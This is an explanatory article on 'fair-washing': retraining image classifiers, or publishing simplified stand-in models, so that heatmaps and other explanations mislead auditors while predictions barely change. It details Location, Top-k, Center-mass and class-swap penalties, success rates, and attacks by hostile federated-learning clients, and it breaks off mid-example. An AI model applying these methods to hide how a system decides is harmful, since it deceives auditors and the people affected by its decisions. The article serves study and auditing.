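# Passive and active fooling of visual explanations as a form of fair-washing

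## What visual explanations show and what fair-washing means

A visual explanation is a picture meant to show what a machine-learning model relied on to make a prediction, most often a heatmap laid over the input image. Developers use these pictures to find faults in a model, and regulators, customers or patients may want them as evidence that the model decides on sensible grounds. Fooling a visual explanation means tampering with it so that it no longer shows what the model relied on, while the model's predictions stay nearly the same. Fair-washing is doing this to make an unfair or unreliable model look fair or trustworthy. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) distinguished passive from active fooling and showed that the owner of an image classifier can do either by retraining it, with a small loss of accuracy.

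### From a class score to a heatmap

An image classifier assigns an image to one class from a fixed list, such as "elephant" or "fire engine". Most work on fooling uses a convolutional neural network, which passes the pixels through many layers of simple units. The network computes a class score $S_c(I)$ for each class $c$ from the image $I$ and predicts the class with the highest score. A saliency map gives each pixel or region of the image a value for its importance to a class score. A saliency map displayed in colour is a heatmap. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual colour scheme, in which red marks features that raise the score and blue marks features that suppress it.

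The simplest such map is the gradient map, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, derived from an easy case. Suppose the score were a plain weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, $S_c(I) = w_c^{\top} I + b_c$. Then the weights would be all the explanation anyone needed, since a pixel with a large weight, positive or negative, matters a lot. The score of a deep network is no weighted sum. But very close to one particular image $I_0$ it behaves almost like one, and the weights there are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels:

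$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}, \qquad M_{ij} = |w_{ij}|$$

The value $M_{ij}$ measures how sensitive the score is to a slight change in the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$. A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, and the map keeps the one with the largest absolute value. One backward pass through the network yields the whole map. Heo and colleagues call the method SimpleGrad.

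There is some evidence that the bright pixels tend to lie on the right object. Simonyan and colleagues entered a 2013 object-finding contest with boxes drawn from gradient maps and got a top-5 error of 46.4%. The winner's error was 29.9%, but the winner had trained on object positions, whereas Simonyan's network had seen only image labels.

Sensitivity is not quite the same as contribution, though. Take a score of $3x_1 + x_2$ and an image in which $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 5$. The gradient map ranks the first pixel higher, although that pixel is black and added nothing to the score. Multiplying each derivative by the pixel's own value repairs this:

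$$R_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

This method, called input times gradient, gives the two pixels 0 and 5, exactly what each contributed. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, interpret it as an estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. In a nonlinear network the estimate can fail completely, even when nobody has tampered with anything. In their two-input example, the output drops from 0.5 to 0.1 as both inputs go from 0 to −1. At the end point a unit between input and output has switched off, so both derivatives are zero and both kinds of map are blank, even though the inputs caused the drop.

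Pixel-level maps also tend to be noisy, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes, and this is one motive for Grad-CAM, a method that works on a late layer of the network instead. Such a layer holds a stack of feature maps, small grids that record where in the image certain patterns occur. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first compute how much the class score $S_c$ depends on each feature map $A^k$. They do so by averaging the derivatives over the $Z$ cells of the grid. Then they add the feature maps together with these averages as weights and set every negative result to zero, an operation called ReLU:

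$$a_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k a_k A^k\Big)$$

A tiny case makes the steps concrete. Let there be two feature maps of two by two cells. The first responds to trunks and is active only at the top left; the second responds to wheels and is active only at the bottom right. For the class "elephant" the weights are 2 and −1:

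$$2\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} - 1\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The result, stretched to the size of the photograph, highlights the top left quarter. The ReLU removed the wheel because it counted against "elephant". Selvaraju and colleagues wanted only regions with a positive influence on the class, and found that without this step the map sometimes also highlights other objects. Real grids are finer, with 14 by 14 cells in the last convolutional layer of the VGG network they used, but are still coarse compared with the image.

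A correct prediction does not guarantee a correct map, as the same numbers illustrate. If the network computes its elephant score by averaging each feature map and adding the averages with weights 2 and −1, the score is 2 × ¼ − 1 × ¼ = ¼. (The averaging shrinks both Grad-CAM weights by the same factor, so the picture stays the same.) If the two active cells changed places in a second network, its score would still be ¼, but its Grad-CAM map would highlight the bottom right. Model manipulation depends on the fact that networks with different internal activations can produce the same output.

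Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, passes the class score backwards through the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) describe it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. At each layer, LRP divides a unit's share of the score, called its relevance, among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each supplied. The total stays the same down to the pixels. Positive relevance marks a pixel as evidence for the class, and negative relevance marks it as evidence against. A constant total is not enough to make a map meaningful. Bach and colleagues construct a rule that preserves the total but gives every pixel the same sign, so every part of an elephant photograph could count as evidence of an elephant. LRP is therefore a family of rules, some more sensible than others. Shrikumar and colleagues proved that, for networks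 built from piecewise-linear units and with the constant terms included, the basic rule is equivalent to input times gradient.

Even heatmaps that nobody has manipulated seem to track the model only loosely. Selvaraju and colleagues covered up patches of 2,510 images, measured how far the model's score fell, and compared the results with the heatmaps. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, which was better than the 0.168 for an older gradient method but low for something that people treat as a view of the model's reasons. A more recent experiment, in *Feature salience* (2026), put a translucent watermark on pictures of animals and trained models on data in which the watermark was or was not a clue to the class. Five attribution methods showed the watermark prominently in both cases, and even for models trained without any watermarked images. The maps looked much like the output of a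 plain edge detector. Any measurement of fooling therefore compares the manipulated map with an original that may itself have reflected the model only roughly.

### Who uses the maps

Developers want to know whether a model has learned the task or a shortcut. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses on the top 250 search-engine images for each word. It did well on further images from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, showing that the model was sorting people by gender. This made sense because 78% of the doctors in the search results were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training images, accuracy rose to 90%. Visual explanations are most useful in cases like this, which depend on the developer wanting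 to find the fault.

In this literature, the provider builds the model and supplies the explanations, and the auditor judges the model by them. The auditor may be a regulator, a hired examiner or the users themselves. Heo and colleagues point out that a regulator can check accuracy with held-back test cases, but bias is harder to check, which makes an explanation method attractive. The provider usually keeps the training data and any earlier version of the model private, so the auditor has nothing to compare the explanation with.

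People affected by a decision have a more personal interest in its explanation. A doctor who gets a diagnosis from a model wants to see whether it rests on the lesion, and a rejected loan applicant wants to know what to change or whether to complain. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) points out that a manipulated explanation keeps people from contesting an unfair decision because they never learn it was unfair.

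The picture alone can sway all of these readers. In another experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues, 54 online workers compared two classifiers, one clearly more accurate, on images where both gave the same correct answer. The workers saw only the answer and the heatmaps. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated the more accurate classifier 1.27 points more reliable than the other when the heatmaps came from a high-resolution version of Grad-CAM. The researchers welcomed this result because the workers placed more trust in the better model. But if heatmaps can change trust even when predictions are identical, a provider has a reason to manipulate them.

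### The origin of fair-washing

The term "fair-washing" comes from work on tables of personal data, not images. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, defined it as "promoting the false perception that a machine learning model respects some ethical values". They imagined a company that fears an audit but doesn't want to change its unfair model. Instead, it publishes a second, simple model as an "explanation" of the first. The second model agrees with the real one about most people but treats groups more equally. European data-protection law asks for explanations of important automated decisions but doesn't define what makes one valid, which Aïvodji and colleagues saw as a loophole.

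Two numbers decide whether the trick works. Fidelity is the share of people for whom the stand-in and the real model give the same answer. Unfairness is the gap between two groups in how often they get the positive prediction:

$$\text{unfairness} = \big|\,P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=1) - P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=0)\,\big|$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the prediction and $s$ is the sensitive attribute, a trait such as race or sex that should not affect the decision. The provider wants an explanation with high fidelity and low unfairness. An algorithm called LaundryML searches for one among rule lists, which are short chains of if-then rules, and penalizes each list for disagreeing with the real model, being unfair and being long. It needs only the real model's predictions, and it produces dozens of candidates from which the provider can pick the most convenient.

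Aïvodji and colleagues tried this on two random forests, a common type of model. They looked for stand-ins at most half as unfair as the original and kept the one with the highest fidelity. For the first forest, which predicted income from US census records, unfairness between men and women fell from 0.13 to 0.058, and fidelity was 90.8%, meaning the stand-in's predictions matched the real model's for that share of people. An automated auditing tool that ranks attributes by influence placed sex second for the real model and last for the stand-in. For the second forest, which predicted reoffending from Florida criminal records, unfairness between racial groups fell from 0.17 to 0.080, but fidelity was only 74.8%. This second result is weak because the stand-in's predictions differed from the model's for about one person in four, which an auditor who could compare the two would notice.

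Individual complaints are easier to deflect, because the stand-in has to match the real decision about only one person, and that is often the only decision the complainant sees. The researchers took 2,634 women to whom the census model had given the unfavourable prediction and measured unfairness among the people most similar to each woman. At the strongest fairness setting, LaundryML found a stand-in for each woman that reproduced her result and had zero unfairness. For each of the 285 black defendants in the Florida data, it found a stand-in at most half as unfair as the real model.

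In the 2019 experiments, fidelity tended to be slightly lower for people outside the "suing group", the group that had demanded the explanation, so an auditor might catch the provider by testing the stand-in on new people. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, using four datasets, four types of real model and several definitions of unfairness, and found little support for it. Simple logistic-regression stand-ins with less than half the unfairness of the real model had fidelity above 92% on census incomes, 96% on bank marketing, 81% on Florida reoffending and 90% on credit-card default. The trade-off between fidelity and unfairness was about the same for people the provider had not seen. An auditor with a second group would catch the cases where fidelity drops sharply but miss most of the others.

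Those four figures are not equally strong evidence, because the credit-card models had an unfairness of only 0.01 to 0.04 to begin with, which left little to hide. The reoffending models had an unfairness of 0.14 to 0.31, depending on the measure, and fidelity was lowest for them. Large biases seem harder to hide than small ones, at least with stand-ins this simple.

Stand-ins also carried over from one real model to another. One built to explain a neural network on the census data had a fidelity of 95% to that network, and 94%, 95% and 93% to three models of other types. This is presumably in part because the four models, all about equally accurate, agree about most people anyway. Even so, a provider can update its model and keep using the old, flattering explanation. Aïvodji and colleagues concluded that fidelity alone cannot show whether an explanation is honest. They proposed looking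 at the whole range of unfairness among stand-ins of a given fidelity, since a range that reaches far below the real model's unfairness leaves the provider room to cheat.

A year later, *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) extended the term from published stand-ins to heatmaps. Here the provider alters the model and leaves the explanation method unchanged. The paper gives the example of a bank whose model scores applicants by gender, with weight 0.9, and by income, with weight 0.1. The gradient explanation consists of these two weights, so it reveals that the model relies mainly on gender. To hide this, the bank adds a third input, taxes paid, which in this example is always 0.4 times income. It then adds 400 to the weight of income and gives taxes a weight of −1,000. The two additions cancel for every real applicant, so the decisions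 stay the same. But the explanation now shows 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, which makes gender seem unimportant.

The cancellation works because taxes are 40% of income for all real applicants, who therefore make up only a small part of all possible inputs. Real photographs are likewise a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels. Anders and colleagues trained image classifiers whose heatmaps took the shape of the number 42 whatever the picture showed, while accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. They credited Heo and colleagues with the idea of manipulating the model. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) still uses "fairwashing" in the wider sense, for altered models whose explanations show a discriminatory feature as unimportant.

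If a company explains its model using a false stand-in, an auditor can ignore the company's document and run a trusted explanation method on the real model. This remedy fails if the company has altered the model itself, because the trusted method then produces the misleading picture.

### What the provider can falsify

An explanation method $g$ turns a model $f$ and an input $x$ into a picture or a text. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) sorts attacks by which of these three the attacker changes, which is useful because each change leaves different traces.

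In model manipulation, the provider changes the weights or structure of $f$ to produce $f'$, so that $f'(x) \approx f(x)$ but $g(f', x) \neq g(f, x)$ for all the inputs concerned. The provider does this once, before the audit, and it also affects images that nobody chose in advance. Heo and colleagues did it by fine-tuning trained networks with an added penalty on the heatmaps. An auditor who suspects manipulation needs something to compare the model with, such as an earlier version.

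Input manipulation changes the image but not the model, so that $f(x') \approx f(x)$ while $g(f, x') \neq g(f, x)$. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that a barely visible change to an image can turn its heatmap into almost any picture the attacker chooses, with the network's output unchanged. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists the gradient map, input times gradient and Grad-CAM among the methods vulnerable to such attacks. Selvaraju and colleagues had earlier called Grad-CAM robust, after it still located a cat and a dog in an image that an attacker had altered so that the network classified it as an airliner with near certainty. But that attack targeted only the prediction, not the heatmap. Input manipulation must be repeated for each image and requires control over the images that the auditor uses.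 It therefore suits an outsider better than a provider, who already owns the model.

Finally, the provider can leave the model and input untouched and falsify the explanation itself. The provider can do this with a published stand-in, as in Aïvodji and colleagues, or by selecting among true statements. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional lender, Bob, who tells Alice that she would have got her loan with 10,000 euros more in income and two more years of work. This is true, but she would also have got it if she had been a man, and Bob should have told her so because he says he prefers explanations with few changes. Hinns and colleagues found such cherry-picking very hard to detect, even for an auditor with full access to the procedure that generated the explanations. A provider could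 do something similar with images by showing only the flattering heatmaps, though an auditor who can run the model on images of their own choosing would have a good chance of exposing it.

Passive and active fooling, as Heo and colleagues use the terms, are both forms of model manipulation. Suppose a photograph contains an elephant and a fire engine, and the model still answers "Indian elephant" after either manipulation. Passive fooling makes the explanation uninformative, so the heatmap highlights pixels, such as those at the edges of the picture, that don't help the viewer understand why the model gave that answer. Active fooling makes the explanation false, so the heatmap highlights the fire engine.

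## Passive fooling: explanations that convey nothing useful

To make heatmaps uninformative, Heo and colleagues fine-tune a finished classifier, which means training it a little further. The retraining looks for weights $w$ that minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \mathcal{L}_C(w) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_F(w)$$

The first term, $\mathcal{L}_C$, is the ordinary classification loss, which is small when the network assigns the right class a high probability. The second, $\mathcal{L}_F$, is a penalty computed from the heatmaps, which is small when they look the way the provider wants. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. If it is too low, the heatmaps hardly change, and if it is too high, accuracy drops. Heo and colleagues used values from 0.25 to 6 for passive fooling. Active fooling uses the same objective but with a penalty that swaps the heatmaps of two classes.

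### Training a heatmap

Ordinary training works because the loss is a differentiable function of the weights. For each weight, a computer can work out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss and adjust the weight accordingly. A heatmap is also a differentiable function of the weights, so it can be trained the same way. For a score of $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient map is $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the map directly.

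In a deep network, the map takes more steps to compute. Heo and colleagues treat the backward pass that produces a Grad-CAM map as an extension of the network and send the training signal through all of it. For gradient-based maps, this means taking derivatives of derivatives, which requires more computation than normal training but not a prohibitive amount. They ran all their experiments on the GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card sold mainly for video games.

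As with the bank that hid its use of gender, different weights can give the same predictions, so retraining can change the explanation without changing the predictions. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are always equal and the correct score is their common value, so any weights that add up to 1 are correct. Let the classification loss be $(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2$ and the penalty $w_1^2$, because the provider wants the first pixel to look irrelevant. A network that starts at (0.9, 0.1) can move to (0, 1), where both terms are zero. Its score for every such image stays the same, but the map now shows only the second pixel as relevant. Real neighbouring pixels are similar but not identical, so an actual provider loses some accuracy. Heo and colleagues explain this geometrically, since two decision boundaries can classify the test images about equally well and still have very different gradients.

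### Location, Top-k and Center-mass

Heo and colleagues tried three penalties. In the formulas below, $h_i(w)$ is the heatmap of $d$ values for the correct class of image $i$, and $w_0$ is the original network's weights. Each penalty is an average over $n$ training images.

Location fooling pulls every heatmap towards one fixed pattern, the mask $m$, whatever the image shows:

$$\mathcal{L}_F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{d}\,\lVert h_i(w) - m \rVert_2^2$$

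The mask is 1 where the provider wants high importance and 0 elsewhere. Heo and colleagues used a frame around the picture, with each side one seventh of the picture's width, which covers just under half the area (24/49). They report that other masks work too.

Top-k fooling suppresses the pixels that mattered most before the retraining. Let $P_{i,k}$ be the $k$ percent of pixels with the highest values in the original map of image $i$. The penalty adds up what remains of their importance:

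$$\mathcal{L}_F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \sum_{j \in P_{i,k}} |h_{i,j}(w)|$$

Center-mass fooling moves the map's centre of gravity as far as possible from where it was. For a single row of pixels, the centre $C$ is the average position weighted by importance:

$$C(h) = \frac{\sum_j j\,h_j}{\sum_j h_j}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_F = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert C(h_i(w)) - C(h_i(w_0)) \rVert_1$$

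Because of the minus sign, minimizing the penalty maximizes the distance. In a picture, the centre has two coordinates instead of one. The formula works well for Grad-CAM, whose values are never negative, but less well for LRP, whose values can be negative. For example, if pixels 1 to 4 have the values (1, 0, 0, −0.9), the formula puts the centre at −26, far outside the image.

Location fooling specifies what the new map should look like. The other two penalties only push the new map away from the original, so where the importance ends up is partly a matter of chance.

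A picture of four pixels in a row makes the difference visible. The original map is (0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1), with the object in the middle, and the mask for the "frame" is (1, 0, 0, 1). After successful Location fooling the map might be (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.8). The Location loss falls from

$$\tfrac14(1 + 0.81 + 0.64 + 0.81) = 0.815 \quad\text{to}\quad \tfrac14(0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04) = 0.0175$$

The dark pixels are now bright and the bright ones dark, but the centre of gravity has barely moved, from 2.56 to 2.42, because the importance at one end balances the importance at the other. The table adds two other maps that would also leave a viewer uninformed. Top-k uses the top half of the pixels, and the centre's shift is given as a share of the distance from the first pixel to the last. The last row gives the thresholds Heo and colleagues set for success.

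| Map | Location loss | Top-k loss | Shift of centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1) | 0.815 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Both ends (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | 0.0175 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Right end (0, 0, 0.1, 0.9) | 0.255 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Blank (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | undefined |
| *Counts as fooled* | *at most 0.2* | *at most 0.3* | *at least 0.1* |

The map with both ends highlighted passes the first two tests and fails the third. The map with only the right end highlighted fails the first test and passes the other two. A blank map is the least informative, yet it passes only Top-k. Success rates for different penalties are therefore not comparable, even though all three penalties count as passive fooling.

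### The fooling success rate

Heo and colleagues turn these thresholds into a single figure per experiment, the fooling success rate or FSR. For each test image they compute a test loss $t_i$, which is the Location or Top-k loss for that image alone or, for Center-mass, the distance the centre moved divided by the picture's diagonal. The FSR is the share of images whose test loss lies in the success range $R$:

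$$\mathrm{FSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{t_i \in R\}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Heo and colleagues set the thresholds by eye. They watched the heatmaps change during retraining, compared them with the test loss at each stage, and put the limit where the fooling looked successful to them. This is reasonable, since any such measure ultimately depends on someone's judgement of a picture, but some of the limits are generous. A nearly flat heatmap, with the value 0.56 throughout the frame and 0.44 everywhere inside it, has a Location loss of 0.194 and would count as successful fooling.

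One reviewer of the paper by Heo and colleagues objected that the FSR measures the change in heatmaps only indirectly, and suggested using the rank correlation between the maps before and after fooling. This would avoid hand-picked thresholds and put all the penalties on one scale. In the four-pixel example, the rank correlation with the original is −0.95 for the map with both ends lit and −0.11 for the map with only the right end lit. These values measure how far each map differs from the original but not whether the importance went where the provider wanted it, so it would have been best to report both the FSR and the rank correlation.

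### How often it worked

Heo and colleagues retrained three convolutional networks, VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, on the training images of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They targeted either Grad-CAM or a version of LRP that stops at a late layer and gives a similarly coarse map. This version was easier to fool than LRP carried down to the pixels. They measured FSRs on 10,000 randomly chosen validation images, which were not used in the retraining. The table gives the "matched" rates, in percent, where the method tested is the one the retraining targeted.

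| Penalty | Method | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Grad-CAM | 89.2 | 97.3 | 81.8 |
| Location | Late-layer LRP | 87.5 | 83.2 | 26.6 |
| Top-k | Grad-CAM | 96.0 | 99.9 | 98.3 |
| Top-k | Late-layer LRP | 96.3 | 61.5 | 53.8 |
| Center-mass | Grad-CAM | 81.0 | 67.3 | 72.7 |
| Center-mass | Late-layer LRP | 99.9 | 63.3 | 51.9 |

All of the 18 rates are above 50% except Location fooling of LRP on DenseNet121, at 26.6%. The average is 87% for Grad-CAM and 69% for LRP, but this gap comes entirely from ResNet50 and DenseNet121. On VGG19, LRP was slightly easier to fool.

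The manipulation reduced accuracy only slightly. On all 50,000 validation images, the original networks picked the right class first 72.4%, 76.1% and 74.4% of the time. The 18 manipulated versions lost 0.3 to 3.1 percentage points, 1.6 on average. ResNet50 lost the most, falling to 73.0% after Location fooling of LRP, but it was still more accurate than the original VGG19. An auditor who sees only the manipulated network therefore has no reason to find its accuracy suspicious.

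However, these figures only measure accuracy, and two networks with similar accuracy can misclassify different images. The classification term compares the network's predictions with the true labels, not with the original network's predictions, so it doesn't directly stop individual predictions from changing. In a later master's thesis, *Training Neural Networks With Manipulated Explanations*, Pasliev (2020) retrained classifiers so that their confidence in each prediction also stayed roughly constant.

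Another of Heo and colleagues' reviewers asked what passive attacks were for and whether the resulting heatmaps would look suspicious. The Location maps surely would, because they highlight the border of every photograph. Heo and colleagues answer that any passive fooling can mislead because it hides the most critical evidence. That argument seems strongest for Top-k, which prescribes no pattern that an auditor might notice. An auditor who knows how noisy unmanipulated heatmaps are might blame the explanation method for an unhelpful one. That could be enough for a provider who only needs to hide a bad feature. Heo and colleagues also ran a deletion test, which covers up pixels in order of importance. The results suggest that a Top-k-fooled network still relied on much the same pixels as before.

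### Transfer to other explanation methods

An auditor may use a different explanation method from the one the provider prepared for. Heo and colleagues therefore tested each manipulated network with the methods that its retraining had not targeted, including a late-layer version of the gradient map, which was too noisy to train against. Fooling transferred in some cases but not others, depending heavily on which method the retraining had targeted and which was used for the test.

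Networks retrained to fool LRP also fooled Grad-CAM on 45% of images, averaged over the nine combinations of penalty and network. Networks retrained to fool Grad-CAM fooled LRP on an average of only 15%. Under a single penalty, the rate could differ even more between networks. With the Center-mass penalty, fooling Grad-CAM also fooled LRP on 66.3% of images for VGG19 but 0.8% for ResNet50. With the Location penalty, fooling LRP also fooled Grad-CAM on 42.1% of images for ResNet50 but 0.8% for VGG19.

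Late-layer gradient maps follow the same pattern. Fooling LRP affected 47% of them on average, while fooling Grad-CAM affected almost none on VGG19 and ResNet50, whatever the penalty. On DenseNet121, however, the gradient maps had an FSR of 92.1% under Location fooling of Grad-CAM. That number is hard to interpret because the results don't include a rate for the untouched network. If DenseNet121's gradient maps were already close to the frame pattern, many would have counted as fooled without any fooling.

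Heo and colleagues attribute the transfer to all three methods depending on gradients in some form, and leave the asymmetry as an open problem. Transfer was most reliable from late-layer LRP to pixel-level LRP, which assigned the true object low or even negative relevance. This is unsurprising, since the pixel-level map continues the late-layer calculation.

Running a second method would thus often have exposed a provider who had fooled only Grad-CAM, but the provider can anticipate this. Pasliev produced a single retrained network that manipulated five kinds of explanation on almost any input: gradient maps, input times gradient, LRP, integrated gradients and occlusion. Integrated gradients add up the derivatives along a path from a blank image to the real one. Occlusion slides a window over the image and records how far the probability of the correct class drops when each part is hidden.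 Because occlusion takes no derivatives, shared gradients can't be the whole reason one network can fool several methods. Pasliev also found that retraining only some of the weights was enough.

### Colour changes in federated learning

*Accuracy is Not Enough* (Riya, Hoque and colleagues, 2025) showed that outsiders who take part in a model's training can degrade its heatmaps, as the provider did in the earlier cases. The setting is federated learning, in which many clients, such as hospitals or phones, train copies of a shared model on their own data. A central server, which never sees the images, averages the clients' model weights, counting clients with more data more heavily, and sends the new model back for another round.

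A hostile client in this scheme recolours its training images. For each image, it tries a range of changes in hue, colour channels, brightness and contrast, discards any that alter the prediction, and keeps the one that makes the Grad-CAM map least like the original. The aim is to weaken the colour contrast between the highlighted region and its background. The client leaves the labels alone, trains on the recoloured images as usual, with no heatmap penalty, and sends in its weights. The bias enters through the data and builds up from round to round.

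Riya and colleagues tested this on four image collections, using the networks MobileNet and DenseNet121. One measure was peak overlap, the share of the most highlighted pixels that the clean and poisoned models have in common. The results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, were as follows.

| Hostile clients | Peak overlap, round 20 | Peak overlap, round 50 | Same predictions, round 50 |
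|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 98.2% |
| 10% | 72.4% | 66.3% | 98.7% |
| 30% | 58.1% | 41.2% | 98.1% |
| 50% | 50.7% | 35.5% | 98.6% |

The paper's abstract reports a reduction of up to 35%, but by these figures the overlap fell *to* 35.5%, a loss of nearly two thirds. The abstract also puts classification accuracy above 96%, but even the unattacked models' accuracy on the task ranged from about 61% to 92%. The agreement between predictions is what held steady. Across all four collections, it was between 92.1% and 98.7% with hostile clients present, and never more than 3.5 points below the figure without them.

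The attack is also less alarming at realistic scales. The threat model assumes a small fraction of hostile clients, and at 10% the models still shared 61% to 71% of their peak pixels after 50 rounds. The pictures with almost no resemblance left come from a run in which more than 80% of clients were hostile. The perfect scores in the rows without hostile clients presumably compare the clean model with itself. Two separate training runs without hostile clients would also produce somewhat different heatmaps, and without knowing how different, it is hard to say how much of the drift at 10% is due to the attack.

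Server-side defences helped only partly. Three methods of combining the clients' weights, all meant to resist outliers, raised peak overlap from 41.3% to between 57.7% and 59.0%. These methods target statistically unusual updates, but the malicious updates look normal because they preserve accuracy.

The result amounts to passive fooling, but the hostile clients have much less control than a provider. They can push the highlighting away from its original location, roughly as Top-k fooling does, but they cannot choose where it goes.

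### Newer networks

The three networks that Heo and colleagues fooled date from the mid-2010s, and MobileNet is from the same generation. Many current image models are vision transformers, which split an image into patches and exchange information between all of them. No published study up to late 2026 appears to have repeated passive heatmap fooling by retraining a vision transformer. The method should work in principle, since a transformer's heatmap is also a differentiable function of its weights, but the success rates and the loss in accuracy are unknown.

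Research on transformers' heatmaps has mostly altered the image instead. *eXIAA* (2025) did so for a vision transformer and a small convolutional network. Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, attacked three versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. On ImageNet, the most highlighted patches before and after the attack had an overlap of 0.45 to 0.55, where 1 would mean no change, while no class probability moved by more than 0.004. The effect was much weaker on another collection, Flickr30k, where the overlap was 0.73 to 0.87. Their test of the attack's components also raises doubts, because a version without the term that targets the heatmap changed the top patches more than the full attack did, with an overlap of 0.72 against 0.79.

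Later work retrained networks to fool other kinds of explanation. A feature visualization is an image that strongly activates one unit of a network. It shows what the unit responds to in general, not why the network classified a particular photograph as it did. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, used nearly the same objective as Heo and colleagues, except that the first term rewards agreement with the original network's outputs. After they retrained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, most of the units in the targeted layer had the same visualizations as one another. This is passive fooling because an auditor learns nothing about a unit from pictures that are the same for every unit.

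Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) report the closest result on transformers in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*. They built a weapon detector on CLIP and trained it to classify assault rifles as harmless. Then they retrained the part of CLIP that responds to such rifles until its visualization resembled a penguin. The detector still classified every rifle as harmless, and the share of other weapons it recognized fell only from 99.3% to 98.0%. They used 0.1% of ImageNet and 400 additional pictures in the retraining to preserve the model's behaviour.

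For their transformers, Bareeva and colleagues trained on the activations instead of their derivatives, because training through second derivatives can be difficult in some architectures. A provider who wanted to fool gradient maps or Grad-CAM on a transformer might have the same difficulty, because both methods use derivatives.

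## Active fooling: explanations that point at the wrong object

A heatmap that highlights the wrong object still looks plausible, unlike one that highlights the border of every photograph. Heo and colleagues define active fooling as intentionally making an explanation method generate false explanations. They acknowledge that "false" could mean many things, but they tested only one, swapping the heatmaps of two classes. After a successful swap, a viewer who asks why the network recognized an elephant gets a heatmap that highlights the fire engine next to it, and vice versa.

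### The swap penalty

The retraining minimizes the same objective as in passive fooling, with a new heatmap penalty. Let $h_i^{E}(w)$ be the map for the class "African elephant" that a network with weights $w$ gives on image $i$, and $h_i^{F}(w)$ its map for "fire engine" on the same image. With $w_0$ for the original weights, $d$ for the number of values in a map and $n$ for the number of images, the penalty is

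$$\mathcal{L}_F = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{d}\Big(\underbrace{\lVert h_i^{E}(w) - h_i^{F}(w_0)\rVert_2^2}_{\text{elephant term}} + \underbrace{\lVert h_i^{F}(w) - h_i^{E}(w_0)\rVert_2^2}_{\text{fire engine term}}\Big)$$

The elephant term is small when the new elephant map looks like the old fire engine map, and the fire engine term is small when the new fire engine map looks like the old elephant map. With the elephant term alone, both maps could highlight the fire engine and look the same to anyone who asked for both.

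The targets here are maps that the original, unmanipulated network produced, so they differ from image to image, unlike the fixed frame used in Location fooling.

### Elephants and fire engines

The penalty only makes sense for images that contain both objects, since a fire engine map has nothing sensible to highlight in a picture without a fire engine. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, so Heo and colleagues built composites, each a two-by-two grid of two elephant photographs and two fire engine photographs. They made 1,300, used 1,100 for retraining and kept 200 for testing.

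They also varied which quarters held the elephants. If the elephants had always been at the top, the network could have learned to highlight the bottom half for "elephant", whatever was there. That would be Location fooling with a separate mask for each class, and it would fail as soon as the objects moved.

The classification loss used separate data, the ordinary ImageNet training photographs. Heo and colleagues call this the key step for maintaining accuracy. The small network from the discussion of Grad-CAM, whose elephant score was twice the average of its trunk map minus the average of its wheel map, shows why it matters. The easiest way to move its elephant heatmap onto the wheel is to exchange the two weights, 2 and −1. In a picture with both objects, this leaves the score unchanged:

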